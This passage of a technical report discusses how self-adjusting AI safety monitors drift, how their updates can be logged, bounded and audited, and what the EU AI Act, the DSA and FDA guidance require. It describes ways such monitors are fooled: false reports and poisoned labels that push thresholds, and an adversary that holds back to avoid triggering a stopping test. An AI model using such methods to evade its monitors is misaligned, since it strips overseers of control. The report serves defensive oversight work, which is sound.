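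SESG gets its labels from its language models and checks, but some monitors train on their own verdicts, as SpamAssassin does in its automatic training. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of this situation. In each round, the learner receives an item with either its true label or the verdict an earlier version of the learner would have given, and it cannot tell which.

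Suppose a monitor has to find the right threshold among 1,000 possible levels. With true labels, it can try the middle of the remaining levels and discard half of them after each mistake, so it finds the threshold after about ten mistakes. But this moves the threshold up and down, so successive versions of the monitor disagree about some items. Either label for such an item could then be a copy of an earlier version's output. If the monitor has no other evidence about the item, the item is in what Dmitriev and colleagues call the trap region, where an adversary can cause mistakes indefinitely.

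A safe method starts with a monitor that flags nothing and makes it stricter only when a label marks a passed item as harmful. No earlier version flagged that item, so the label cannot have been copied from an earlier version's output and must be true. However, an adversary can force hundreds of mistakes instead of about ten. If items arrive at random, the expected number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

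Reversing the method would be better for a safety monitor. The monitor would flag everything at first and relax its threshold only when a label marks a flagged item as harmless. The same argument applies, and all the mistakes would be false alarms. In both versions, the threshold can move in only one direction, so the monitor cannot readjust if traffic changes back. The theory also assumes that the correct verdicts never change. Dmitriev and colleagues do not establish how much a small share of audited labels would help, which is probably the most useful question for an operator.

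### When successful alarms spoil the training data

Accurate training data can still mislead a classifier. If a hospital's model correctly warns that a patient may die, and doctors then save the patient, the record shows dangerous symptoms followed by survival. A model that retrains on such records learns to underestimate the danger of those symptoms.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated retraining a deployed model, using data from 130,000 patients. They divided intensive care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, and simulated its use in the next. They then changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals and retrained the model, holding its sensitivity at 90%.

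When the alarms prevented just 5% of the deaths they predicted, specificity fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining, raising false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who would survive. The retrained model underestimated risk, so keeping sensitivity at 90% meant flagging many more of these patients.

That result is at the upper end of the range. In the version published in a medical journal, specificity fell by a relative 9% to 39% after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Vaid and colleagues found that performance varied a lot from one period to the next. Excluding patients whose care the model had influenced, or marking them in the data, did not fully restore specificity.

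The same problem could be much worse for a guardrail that learns from reports of actual harm. If the example monitor blocks 40 of the 50 harmful messages, only the other ten can lead to a report. Labelling every unreported message as harmless would then mislabel 80% of the harmful ones. An operator can avoid this by labelling messages according to their content, as Sangfor does, or by leaving blocked messages out of the training data, though that removes most of the examples of harm.

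Retraining can still help when the model has not affected the outcomes in its training data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on six years of emergency department records that its predictions could not have influenced. Retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

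*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients even while its measured performance after deployment stays good. If a model predicts that a treatment will fail and doctors withhold it for that reason, the patient's decline makes the prediction look correct.

### Continuous adaptation and resets

Some image classifiers use test-time adaptation to adapt to new conditions without labels. One well-known method, Tent, adjusts some of the classifier's weights after each batch of images to make its predictions more confident. This can help when fog or camera noise makes images look unfamiliar, but it can also make the classifier more confident in wrong answers.

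Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested such methods on sequences of 7.5 million images with gradually changing distortions. All but one of the existing methods eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. The researchers then reset the classifier to its original weights every 1,000 batches. The table shows average accuracy in percent at three levels of difficulty.

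| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA, which is ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Regular resets (RDumb) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Both successful methods keep the classifier close to its original weights. When Press and colleagues used a different type of network, even EATA did worse than the unadapted classifier, but regular resets still helped. Test length also mattered. On an older test a tenth as long, ETA reached 43.8% and showed no sign of collapse.

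A gradual update can hide the same problem for longer. Many methods train the classifier to agree with a second copy, called the teacher, whose weights follow the classifier's slowly:

$$\text{new teacher}=\beta\times\text{old teacher}+(1-\beta)\times\text{classifier}.$$

With the usual β of 0.999, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. By then, almost all of the teacher comes from weights learned through the classifier's self-training.

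*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with a teacher that never changes. Four methods ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted classifier in 21 of 40 long tests with slowly changing teachers, but in only three with frozen teachers. Negative flips increased in most tests with changing teachers and remained steady when the teachers were frozen.

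Freezing the teacher also limits useful adaptation. In one long test, it reduced the accuracy of a method called CoTTA from 52.8% to 35.4%, though negative flips were still rising in the version without a frozen teacher. With batches of 64 images, resets averaged 53.3% accuracy across five tests, compared with 50.4% for the best method with a frozen teacher. With batches of ten, the frozen teacher was more accurate, at 48.8% compared with 46.2% for resets.

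Researchers have also tried to improve on fixed resets. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets the classifier when a test detects harmful drift, and reports accuracy two to three percentage points higher than with regular resets. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) describes a more complicated method, PeTTA, that beat resets in every comparison, though the resets were added to a different adaptation method from the one Press and colleagues used. In Sójka and colleagues' tests, PeTTA was about level with RDumb on small batches and nearly seven points behind on larger ones.

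These experiments used unlabeled images, so they don't show how quickly a guardrail would decline. But they do suggest that short tests are unreliable. AdaptiveGuard's longest test had about 490 updates, while each of Press and colleagues' sequences had about 117,000.

Resetting a guardrail to its original weights would also erase what it had learned about new attacks. SESG avoids this by training each version from the base model on all the data it has kept. This removes errors in the old weights but not those in the data, so a full reset would require removing the bad examples too.

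## Reconstructing which rule the monitor applied at a given moment

Suppose an auditor asks why a guardrail let a particular message through last Tuesday. With a frozen monitor, an engineer can look up the version that was running, score the message again and compare the result with the threshold. If the monitor has adjusted itself since Tuesday, its current settings don't answer the question. The auditor needs to know:

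- the threshold at the moment the guardrail scored the message
- the version of the model, including any rules or stored cases it used
- every piece of feedback that had shaped the threshold and the model by then
- the order in which the monitor processed that feedback

An auditor can explain a verdict using the threshold and model version, for instance by showing that the message scored 0.89 and the threshold was 0.90. An auditor who suspects false reports may also want to know why the threshold was 0.90, and for that they need the feedback the monitor received and the order in which it arrived.

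### The same events in two orders

If every event moves the threshold up or down by a fixed amount, the order of events can affect the final threshold only when the threshold's range is limited. Suppose a threshold starts at 0.89, rises by 0.02 for each confirmed false alarm, falls by 0.02 for each confirmed miss and can never exceed 0.90. If reviewers confirm two false alarms and one miss, the threshold ends at 0.88 if the miss is confirmed last and at 0.90 otherwise.

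| Order of events | After one event | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, false alarm, miss | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Miss, false alarm, false alarm | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Without the limit, the threshold would end at 0.91 in both cases. With the limit, the monitor flags a message that scores 0.89 if the miss came last, but passes it if the miss came first. The auditor can't determine the order from a daily summary that lists two false alarms and one miss.

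The log has to record when the monitor applied each piece of feedback, which can be long after the reviewer made the judgment or the message arrived. In the heart monitor that Vashagh and Vashagh studied, changing only the order of true diagnoses suppressed some warnings.

### What an operator loses without these records

Without these records, nobody can replay a past decision. If the monitor blocks a message on Tuesday and the sender appeals on Friday, the operator can only run the message through Friday's version of the monitor. Even if the message passes, the operator can't tell from that whether Tuesday's block was an error or a correct use of a stricter threshold.

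Test results also go out of date. Checking the example monitor's miss rate meant reviewing about 15,400 messages it had passed. At 10,000 messages a day, a monitor that updates every five minutes would go through about 450 versions before it had passed that many. The measured miss rate would be an average over all those versions and might not describe the one running when the test ended.

Responsibility for a threshold is harder to reconstruct than the threshold itself. Someone approves each release of a frozen monitor, but when an update rule moves a threshold to 0.90, nobody has decided on that value. An engineer chose the step size long before, reviewers gave their honest verdicts, and a manager left the system running. A complete log may only show that nobody approved the change, so the operator has to make a named person responsible for the update rule and its limits.

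### A system that writes its own rules

The Self-Improving Safety Framework (SISF) is a good test case because its new rules take effect before anyone has seen them. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes the system, which was built mainly to protect Mistral-7B, a language model without safety training. A filter checks each prompt against a store of rules. If the prompt passes, Mistral answers it, and another language model, GPT-4o, checks the answer. If GPT-4o classifies the answer as harmful, the system withholds it and a third model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a rule to block similar prompts.

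Some rules are word patterns. One blocks any prompt in which "crack", "bypass", "hack" or "decrypt" comes shortly before "passwords" or "security", so it would also block a question about how to stop people who hack passwords. Other rules block prompts whose meaning is close to that of an earlier harmful prompt. Each of these similarity rules has its own threshold, such as 0.85 or 0.90, so the system keeps adding thresholds as it runs.

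Slater tested two versions of SISF on the same 520 harmful prompts, starting each with no rules. The figures for the later version are averages over five runs.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| When GPT-4o judges an answer | after the user receives it | before the user receives it |
| Harmful prompts that succeeded | 45.58% | 0.27% |
| Harmful prompts that the rules blocked | 283 | 278 |
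| Rules written | 234 | 240 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 0% | 4.38% |

The self-written rules blocked about as many harmful prompts in both versions. The large improvement came from checking answers before users saw them, and Slater acknowledges that the success rate would have stayed low without any rules. The rules mainly save time, because they check a prompt in 11 to 15 milliseconds, while GPT-4o takes about a second to judge an answer. They also generalise to some extent. In a separate test, rules learned from half of the prompts blocked 178 of the other 260. But all the prompts were direct requests from one dataset, and Slater did not test disguised attacks or long conversations.

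A false alarm rate of 4.38% would mean about 436 false alarms in the message example, compared with 199 at a threshold of 0.8. The word patterns seem to be responsible, since a version that used only those blocked 5% of harmless prompts, while one that used only similarity rules blocked none. Test results also need a version number, because someone who quoted the earlier false alarm rate for the later system would be badly wrong.

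### What an auditor of SISF would lack

SISF's rules are readable, so an auditor can learn more from them than from a change in a classifier's weights. The system keeps the rules in the program's memory and marks each one as active or inactive. Operators can view every rule and switch it on or off.

Slater describes no version numbers, no record of when each rule took effect and no log of which rules operators switched on or off. An auditor might find a rule that should have blocked last Tuesday's message, but could not tell whether GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rule on Wednesday or an operator had switched it off on Monday. A restart would erase the rules unless someone had saved a copy.

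Replaying a day's traffic would not reliably recreate the rules the monitor had that day. Slater's five runs used the same prompts but produced different numbers of rules, with a standard deviation of 16, because language models don't always give the same output for the same input. The order of the prompts also matters, since a rule written after one prompt can block the next before GPT-4o can judge the answer. OpenAI runs both GPT models, and Slater warns that their behaviour may change without notice.

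Nobody approves a rule before it takes effect. People can switch rules off later, but 520 harmful prompts produce about 240 rules, which is a lot to check. Slater points out that an attacker could get the system to create rules broad enough to block ordinary users, but did not test this.

*AutoSpec* (2026) shows that automatic changes can be easier to follow. It collects cases that an AI agent's safety rules got wrong, searches for the few conditions that separate safe cases from unsafe ones, and turns these conditions into small rule edits that people can audit. The edited rules reached F1 scores of 98% for agents that run code and 93% for agents that act in physical settings. An auditor would still need to know when each edit took effect and who accepted it.

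### Numbered versions

An operator can make reconstruction much easier by applying updates in batches, perhaps once a day. The rule each batch produces gets a version number, which the monitor stores with every decision. A record-keeping guide from aai-institute similarly recommends unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced a model.

The drawback of daily updates is that the threshold can be out of date for up to a day. If the right threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.87 just after an update, the example monitor will raise about 100 extra false alarms before the next update. If it falls from 0.87 to 0.80, the monitor will miss about seven more harmful messages.

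Recording continuous changes takes little storage if only the threshold moves. Storing an eight-byte number with each of 10,000 daily decisions takes 80 kilobytes a day. If the whole model must be saved, a guardrail the size of AdaptiveGuard needs about 270 megabytes per copy at two bytes per parameter, so saving it every five minutes would take about 79 gigabytes a day.

### A log that shows tampering

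The operator also needs a log of the updates themselves, with the old and new settings, the time each change took effect, the feedback behind it and the person or rule that authorised it. To make later alterations detectable, the operator can link the entries with a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each new fingerprint depends on the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

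$$h_t=H(h_{t-1},\ \text{entry}_t).$$

If someone alters Tuesday's entry, its fingerprint and all later ones stop matching. The operator could still recalculate the whole chain, so an outsider should regularly receive a copy of the latest fingerprint. Each fingerprint typically takes up only 32 bytes. But the fingerprints only show that nobody changed an entry afterwards, so an entry that was false from the start will still pass the check.

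### Replay tests

A log can be incomplete without anyone noticing, so the operator should test it regularly. An engineer restores a past version of the monitor from the records, reruns some of the items that version judged, and compares the new verdicts with the logged ones. If 1% of logged decisions cannot be reproduced, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

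These tests take computing time, and the operator has to keep the old items. They are also less useful when a monitor relies on another company's language model, because the operator may not be able to restore the version that was running. In that case, the operator has to save the model's verdicts and any rules it wrote. An engineer can then check what the monitor did with those outputs, but not how the model produced them.

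### Keeping feedback and deleting personal data

Messages and user reports often contain personal data, which the operator may have to delete before an auditor asks for it. Deleting an entry from a linked log would also break the chain of fingerprints.

The operator can avoid this by storing the text separately. The log then contains only the type of feedback, its effect on the threshold and a fingerprint of the text combined with a random key. When the operator deletes the text and the key, the chain stays intact and an auditor can still recalculate the threshold. But the auditor can no longer check whether the report was true, which matters most when poisoning is suspected.

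Retrained models are harder to deal with. Once some of the training examples for an old version are gone, nobody can rebuild it exactly, and a saved copy of the model may retain some of the personal data.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act will require some of these records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A spam filter or chatbot guardrail will usually not qualify unless it is part of a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants.

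The rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems already in use on those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Moving a threshold by a rule fixed in advance would probably not count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

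The current wording of Article 12 of the AI Act, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It does not mention thresholds, model versions or protection against tampering. A regulator could reasonably argue that logs without the threshold fail to provide the "traceability" the article requires, but the wording does not settle the question.

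Article 12 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the results. They don't have to record the score needed for a match or inputs that produced no match. An auditor with only the required records could not find out why the system failed to recognise someone on a particular day.

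The logs must also help identify a "substantial modification", but many threshold changes would not qualify. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* covers only changes that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment. Providers must describe planned changes in the instructions for use, so a customer would know that the threshold can move but not necessarily when it has moved.

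Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address any remaining feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops can change the distribution of the data a model receives. A monitor that learns from reviews of its own alarms creates this kind of loop. Providers must limit the loop, but this duty does not require them to record each update. Article 15 also requires providers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and an update can make that figure out of date.

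Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Organisations that use the system have a similar duty. Six months is short for investigating slow change, since it would cover little more than half of the 47-week rise in harm in the earlier example. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but the documentation need not include a history of the threshold.

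The Act does more to establish who is responsible. Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications and to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. These requirements should at least make clear who is responsible for an update rule, even if nobody approves each change it makes.

### Reporting under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and other intermediaries in the EU. According to the European Commission, providers have had to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year since 17 February 2024. Under the wording in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, they must describe their automated tools and give the tools' purposes, indicators of accuracy, possible error rate and safeguards. Most micro and small enterprises are exempt.

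These reports do not have to include a threshold or the date it changed, and annual averages can hide a change completely. If the example monitor spent half the year at 0.8 and half at 0.9, its average false alarm rate would be 1.25% and its average sensitivity 70%. If error rates change evenly between those thresholds, a monitor that stayed at 0.85 all year would have the same averages. When Meta lowered its threshold for hiding hateful comments in October 2023, a newspaper reported the details.

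Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the standard figures, counts of removals and appeals, also cannot show whether moderation is accurate, and calls for precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity). These would be more informative, but a yearly average of either could still hide a threshold change.

The DSA's public database of moderation decisions is more detailed. *Automated Transparency* (2024) describes how platforms must give "clear and specific" reasons for their decisions and submit anonymised copies to the database. A sudden drop in the number of entries could suggest that a threshold had risen. But a change in traffic could also reduce the count, and platforms don't submit entries for messages they let through.

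The largest platforms must also undergo independent audits under Article 37 of the DSA. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations because outsiders have long been unable to verify platforms' disclosures. An auditor could ask a platform for the history of its thresholds, but the platform can provide that history only if it kept the records.

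## Which updates may run alone and which need approval

Good records let an operator trace a bad update after it has done damage. To limit the damage a bad update can do, the operator has to decide beforehand what the monitor may change by itself, and how far and how fast.

### A range and a speed limit

Suppose the example monitor handles 10,000 messages a day and may move its threshold between 0.75 and 0.85, by at most 0.01 a day. If false reports, poisoned traffic or a faulty rule push the threshold up from 0.80, it stops at 0.85 after five days. The monitor then catches about 35 of the day's 50 harmful messages, down from 40. Without the upper limit, it would catch only 30 after ten days, and after 20 days the threshold would reach 1 and the monitor would flag nothing.

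The range also blocks justified changes. In an earlier example, a change in harmless traffic raised false alarms from 199 to 355 a day. Suppose a threshold of 0.90 would bring them back to 199, but the range lets the monitor undo only half of the increase. It then raises about 277 false alarms a day, 78 too many, until someone approves a higher limit. If approval takes two weeks, the monitor wrongly flags about 1,100 extra harmless messages. As with any cap on the threshold, the operator also loses the long-run guarantee on false alarms.

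A range stops protecting anyone if the operator keeps re-centring it on the current threshold. If the operator resets it every month to 0.05 either side, steady upward pressure would raise the threshold to 0.85, 0.90 and then 0.95 in three months, though each reset looks modest.

The speed limit has to cap the threshold's total movement per day. With a limit of 0.01 per update, a monitor that updates every five minutes could still move the threshold from one end of the scale to the other in a day, because it makes 288 updates. A daily limit also slows urgent changes. If the right threshold falls from 0.87 to 0.80, a monitor limited to 0.01 per day needs a week to follow and misses at least 21 extra harmful messages in that time.

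### What each safeguard prevents and costs

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | Large threshold changes, whatever the cause | Blocks large changes that are justified |
| Speed limit | Sudden changes that nobody has time to notice | Slows urgent changes and does not cap the total |
| Fixed reference | Small losses that add up | Goes out of date as traffic changes |
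| Protected set of known harms | Updates that forget a known threat | Says nothing about unknown threats |
| Trial beside the old version | Surprises in live traffic | Delays the update and misses harm that both versions pass |
| Human approval | Changes that nobody has judged worthwhile | Takes time, and people can examine only a few updates properly |
| Rollback | A bad update staying in use | Cannot undo past harm and also removes good changes |

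Limits on a threshold's range and speed of change work only while the scores mean the same thing. After retraining, a threshold of 0.80 may be much stricter or more lenient than before, so the operator has to limit error rates relative to a fixed reference instead. The latest version is a poor reference because small losses can add up over successive updates, as they did in simulations by Feng and colleagues.

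A protected set contains harmful messages that every future version must flag, so the threshold cannot rise above the lowest score in the set. If that score is 0.84, the threshold stops at 0.84 even though the range allows 0.85. The operator has to control who can add to the set, because one added message that scores 0.30 would force the monitor to flag everything above 0.30. The set also has the same weakness as the SpamBayes defence, which missed attacks on messages unlike those in its test set.

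A trial run is often the easiest way to judge a proposed threshold. The new version scores live traffic without acting on it, and reviewers look only at messages on which it and the current version disagree. In the example, moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 changes about 80 verdicts a day, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 40 minutes. Reviewers would find about 75 prevented false alarms and five new misses. Measuring the monitor's overall miss rate, by comparison, took 128 hours of review.

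Human approval is most useful when it is reserved for a few meaningful decisions. A person can decide whether preventing 75 false alarms is worth five misses, but can't properly consider 288 threshold changes a day. Sangfor, for example, has people confirm each new threat.

Rollback needs an earlier version that is known to be good, as does Kloft and Laskov's safeguard against poisoning. Rolling back a threshold is fast because it is a single number, but with a retrained classifier the operator also has to remove the bad training data.

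### Tightening automatically, loosening only with approval

If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, an obvious policy is to let the monitor become stricter on its own but require approval before it becomes more lenient. This blocks a gradual drift towards leniency, including drift caused by false complaints about false alarms.

However, the policy fails badly when an operator adds it to the simple update rule, which relies on occasional rises to offset many tiny reductions. If every rise has to wait for approval, only the reductions take effect. With a 1% target and a step of 0.01, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0 within 8,000 harmless messages, less than a day's traffic, and the monitor then flags everything even though no one has attacked it.

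Recalibrating once a day avoids this collapse, but the monitor still becomes stricter by chance. Each day's data yields a different threshold, and the monitor keeps the lowest one so far. By a rough calculation, a threshold that should stay at 0.87 would fall to about 0.856 within a month, and false alarms would rise from 1% to 1.2%. Real traffic varies more from day to day than this calculation assumes, so the actual effect would probably be larger.

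Attackers can exploit the policy too. They can report harmless messages as misses, or make a rival's ordinary content look dangerous, and the monitor will start blocking that content without approval. Honest reviewers could have the same effect if their idea of harm widens as serious cases become rarer. Reversing these changes then has to wait for someone's approval, which can take months, as with Meta's temporary thresholds of October 2023.

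The best reply is to limit automatic changes in both directions. With a range of 0.75 to 0.85, false reports of misses can lower the threshold only to 0.75. This would add about 75 false alarms a day if they keep rising at the rate seen between 0.90 and 0.80, which is unpleasant but much better than blocking everything. The two limits need not be equally far from the starting point. A guardrail against weapons requests might have a range of 0.70 to 0.82, while a spam filter might use 0.78 to 0.90.

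An operator can also make automatic tightening temporary. The threshold would return to its last approved value after, say, seven days unless someone confirmed the stricter one. The monitor could then respond to an attack overnight without blocking ordinary users for months, and it would never become more lenient than a person had already approved.

### Checks that stay valid however long they run

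Automatic changes require a check that the monitor still works, and the operator will want to run it often. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate is unsuitable, because a perfectly working monitor would fail about 18 daily tests a year. If each failure triggered a rollback, the operator would soon switch the test off.

One solution is to divide a fixed error allowance among all future checks, much as Sun and colleagues do when approving updates. With a total allowance of δ, check number *t* can use

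$$\delta_t=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2t^2}.$$

With a total error allowance of 5%, the first check uses 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The chance of even one false result over the monitor's lifetime then stays at or below 5%. Each later check needs more labels than the last to reach the same precision.

The check also has to use feedback that the monitor doesn't use. In the earlier example of false reports, a check based on the same reports would have shown a false alarm rate of 2%, so the monitor would still have seemed too strict. Independent reviewers checking a random sample would have found the real rate, 0.5%.

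*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI models that predict the consequences of actions. When such a model evaluates another system, its evidence is weaker the less independent it is of that system, and shared data can make both fail together. For a monitor, independence means separate reviewers, a sample the monitor does not choose, and a test set its updates cannot alter.

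### A controller that must prove its error rate is acceptable

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, combine this kind of check with a system that chooses its own repairs. The controller, which they published in March 2026, compares recent inputs with a fixed reference and estimates what kind of drift has occurred. It then requests correct labels for a random sample of the latest 1,024 items and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate:

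$$U_t=\hat{R}_t+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6\,\delta_t}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}_t$ is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the number of labels and $\delta_t$ is the check's share of the error allowance. If $U_t$ is at most 20%, the controller may recalibrate the model, adapt it slightly, request more labels or do nothing. If $U_t$ is higher, the controller hands cases to people and schedules a rollback. If it has rolled back too recently to do so again, it schedules retraining instead.

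The researchers tested the controller on three streams of images. The table shows how many time steps each method spent above the 20% error limit.

| Method | Tissue images from several hospitals | Objects in photos and drawings | Small images with artificial drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without any response | 46 | 63 | 52 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Controller without the check | 7 | 11 | 8 |
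| Controller with the check | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the check increased operating costs by 26% to 32%, on a scale the researchers chose. Constant adaptation had more than twice the operating cost of the full controller and intervened in about 80% of the time steps when nothing was wrong. On a stream of product reviews, the check reduced violations from six to none.

Lamaakal and colleagues also added noise to the signals the controller uses to recognise drift. On the tissue images, violations rose from none to two at the highest noise level, and unnecessary interventions rose from 10% to 18%. The result is encouraging, but the labels used for the check stayed correct, so the experiment shows only that a reliable check can compensate for unreliable drift signals. It did not test what happens when the reviewers are wrong or someone poisons the labels.

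Under the published settings, the controller requests at most 64 labels at a time. For 64 labels, the formula gives a margin of 31 percentage points at the first check, which alone exceeds the 20% limit. Even with no errors in the sample, the first check would need 180 labels to pass, and the thousandth would need 371. The controller presumably pools labels from several requests, because otherwise it could never have passed the check.

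A safety monitor would need a different measure of error, because if the check counts all mistakes equally, a monitor that flags nothing has an error rate of 0.5% in the message example and passes easily. Counting only misses fixes this but requires a better formula. The inequality behind the current formula needs about 666,000 labels to show in a single check that misses make up less than 0.15% of traffic, even if none of the labels reveals a miss. An exact calculation for rare events needs about 2,000.

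The fallback would also take a lot of reviewers' time. If the example guardrail sent every message to human reviewers whenever it failed a check, they would need about 83 hours to review one day's traffic. Returning to the last approved threshold is more realistic, if the operator has saved it.

### Stopping once evidence of harm accumulates

A result from October 2026 offers a check that suits a slow build-up of harm. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026), a test runs alongside an AI system in use and permanently stops it when harmful events become too frequent. The operator first sets an acceptable rate $p_0$ and a number of trials *H*. If *K* of the first *t* trials were harmful, the test calculates

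$$M_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(\frac{r_j}{p_0}\right)^{K}\left(\frac{1-r_j}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K},$$

where the rates $r_j$ are spread evenly between $p_0$ and 1. This works like the gambler described earlier, except that the starting money is divided among many bets, each on a different harmful rate. The system stops when the total has grown by a factor of 1/α. If the true rate never exceeds $p_0$, the chance of ever stopping is at most α.

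Spreading the bets matters because a single bet can miss a moderate rise. Suppose the acceptable rate is 20% and the test bets only on a rate of 60%. That bet loses money on average whenever the true rate is below about 39%, so a lasting rise from 20% to 35% might never trigger a stop.

Singh also proves a limit that holds whatever an adversary does. For *H* of at least 8, the number of harmful events before the stop can exceed the acceptable number by at most

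$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\left(\ln\frac{H}{\alpha}+\frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)}+1.$$

To apply this test to the example monitor, an operator could regularly run newly labelled harmful messages through it. The monitor normally misses 20% of them. With 1,000 such messages and α = 5%, the test would allow at most about 75 more misses than expected. If the miss rate doubled to 40%, the test would typically stop after roughly 45 messages.

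The limit is far less useful for rare events. If each trial is an ordinary message and the acceptable miss rate is 0.1%, the formula allows about 1,145 extra misses in 10,000 messages. The test might well react sooner, but this isn't guaranteed.

Singh tested the method in simulated banking tasks against an adversary that knew the stopping rule and could see its current value. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks. The method stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs and none of the 48 harmless ones, but with so few harmless runs, the true rate of false stops could be as high as 6%.

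Early stopping can account for about 70% of the reduction in violations. The average number of completed attempts fell from 24.00 to 12.21, and at the original violation rate, that many attempts would have produced about 6.1 violations. The rest of the reduction suggests that the adversary held back to avoid triggering the test.

The method requires trustworthy records of what happened and a permanent stop. Switching off a safety monitor would leave the service behind it unprotected, so stopping a self-adjusting monitor should mean returning it to an approved version and preventing further changes until people have investigated.

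### A practical division of updates

An update can reasonably run alone if the operator can state its limits in advance, measure its effects quickly and reverse it. That suggests the following division:

| Update | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Small threshold change within a fixed range | Runs alone, with a daily limit and an independent check |
| Threshold change beyond the range, in either direction | Needs approval |
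| New rule to block an attack in progress | Runs alone for a few days, then lapses unless someone approves it |
| Retrained classifier | Needs approval after a trial on live traffic |
| Return to the last approved version | Runs alone |
| Change to the range, target rate, feedback source or check | Always needs approval |

Temporary blocking rules also need a limit on how much traffic they can affect, because unreviewed rules can block many harmless messages, as they did in Slater's tests.

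Changes to the limits on a monitor's adjustments are the most important to review, because a monitor that could widen its own range or choose its own reviewers would have no effective limits. The operator may also need to treat updates more cautiously for some services than for others. A bad threshold in a spam filter is easy to reverse, but a guardrail that lets through help with a weapon may cause irreversible harm.

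### Planned changes to medical software

US regulation of medical devices has moved towards a similar division. Under the general rule, a manufacturer must ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works for "locked" software, whose behaviour changes only with a new release, but is slow for software that regularly learns from new data.

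In 2019 the FDA proposed a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and the FDA reviews them together with the original device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. According to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects.

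The earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains these parts in detail. The description should list a limited number of specific changes and state how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether they will apply to all devices or only some. For each change, the protocol should cover the data, retraining, performance tests and release, with pass marks set in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

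The guidance allows changes that software makes automatically but says they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for these changes, which are similar to the permitted range discussed above. Its questions for manufacturers include whether there will be criteria for rolling back an update, and how they will make sure that a gain in sensitivity does not reduce specificity too much.

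One of its hypothetical examples closely resembles a safety monitor. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. Because every update is compared with the original, a margin of five points would let the example monitor's threshold rise only to 0.825, however many updates it received.

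In the same example, retraining also enables the software to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan did not cover such predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new review. In another example, a manufacturer changes ventilator software but has to determine the correct answers by a different standard than the one in the protocol. This also requires a new review, even though the plan listed the change.

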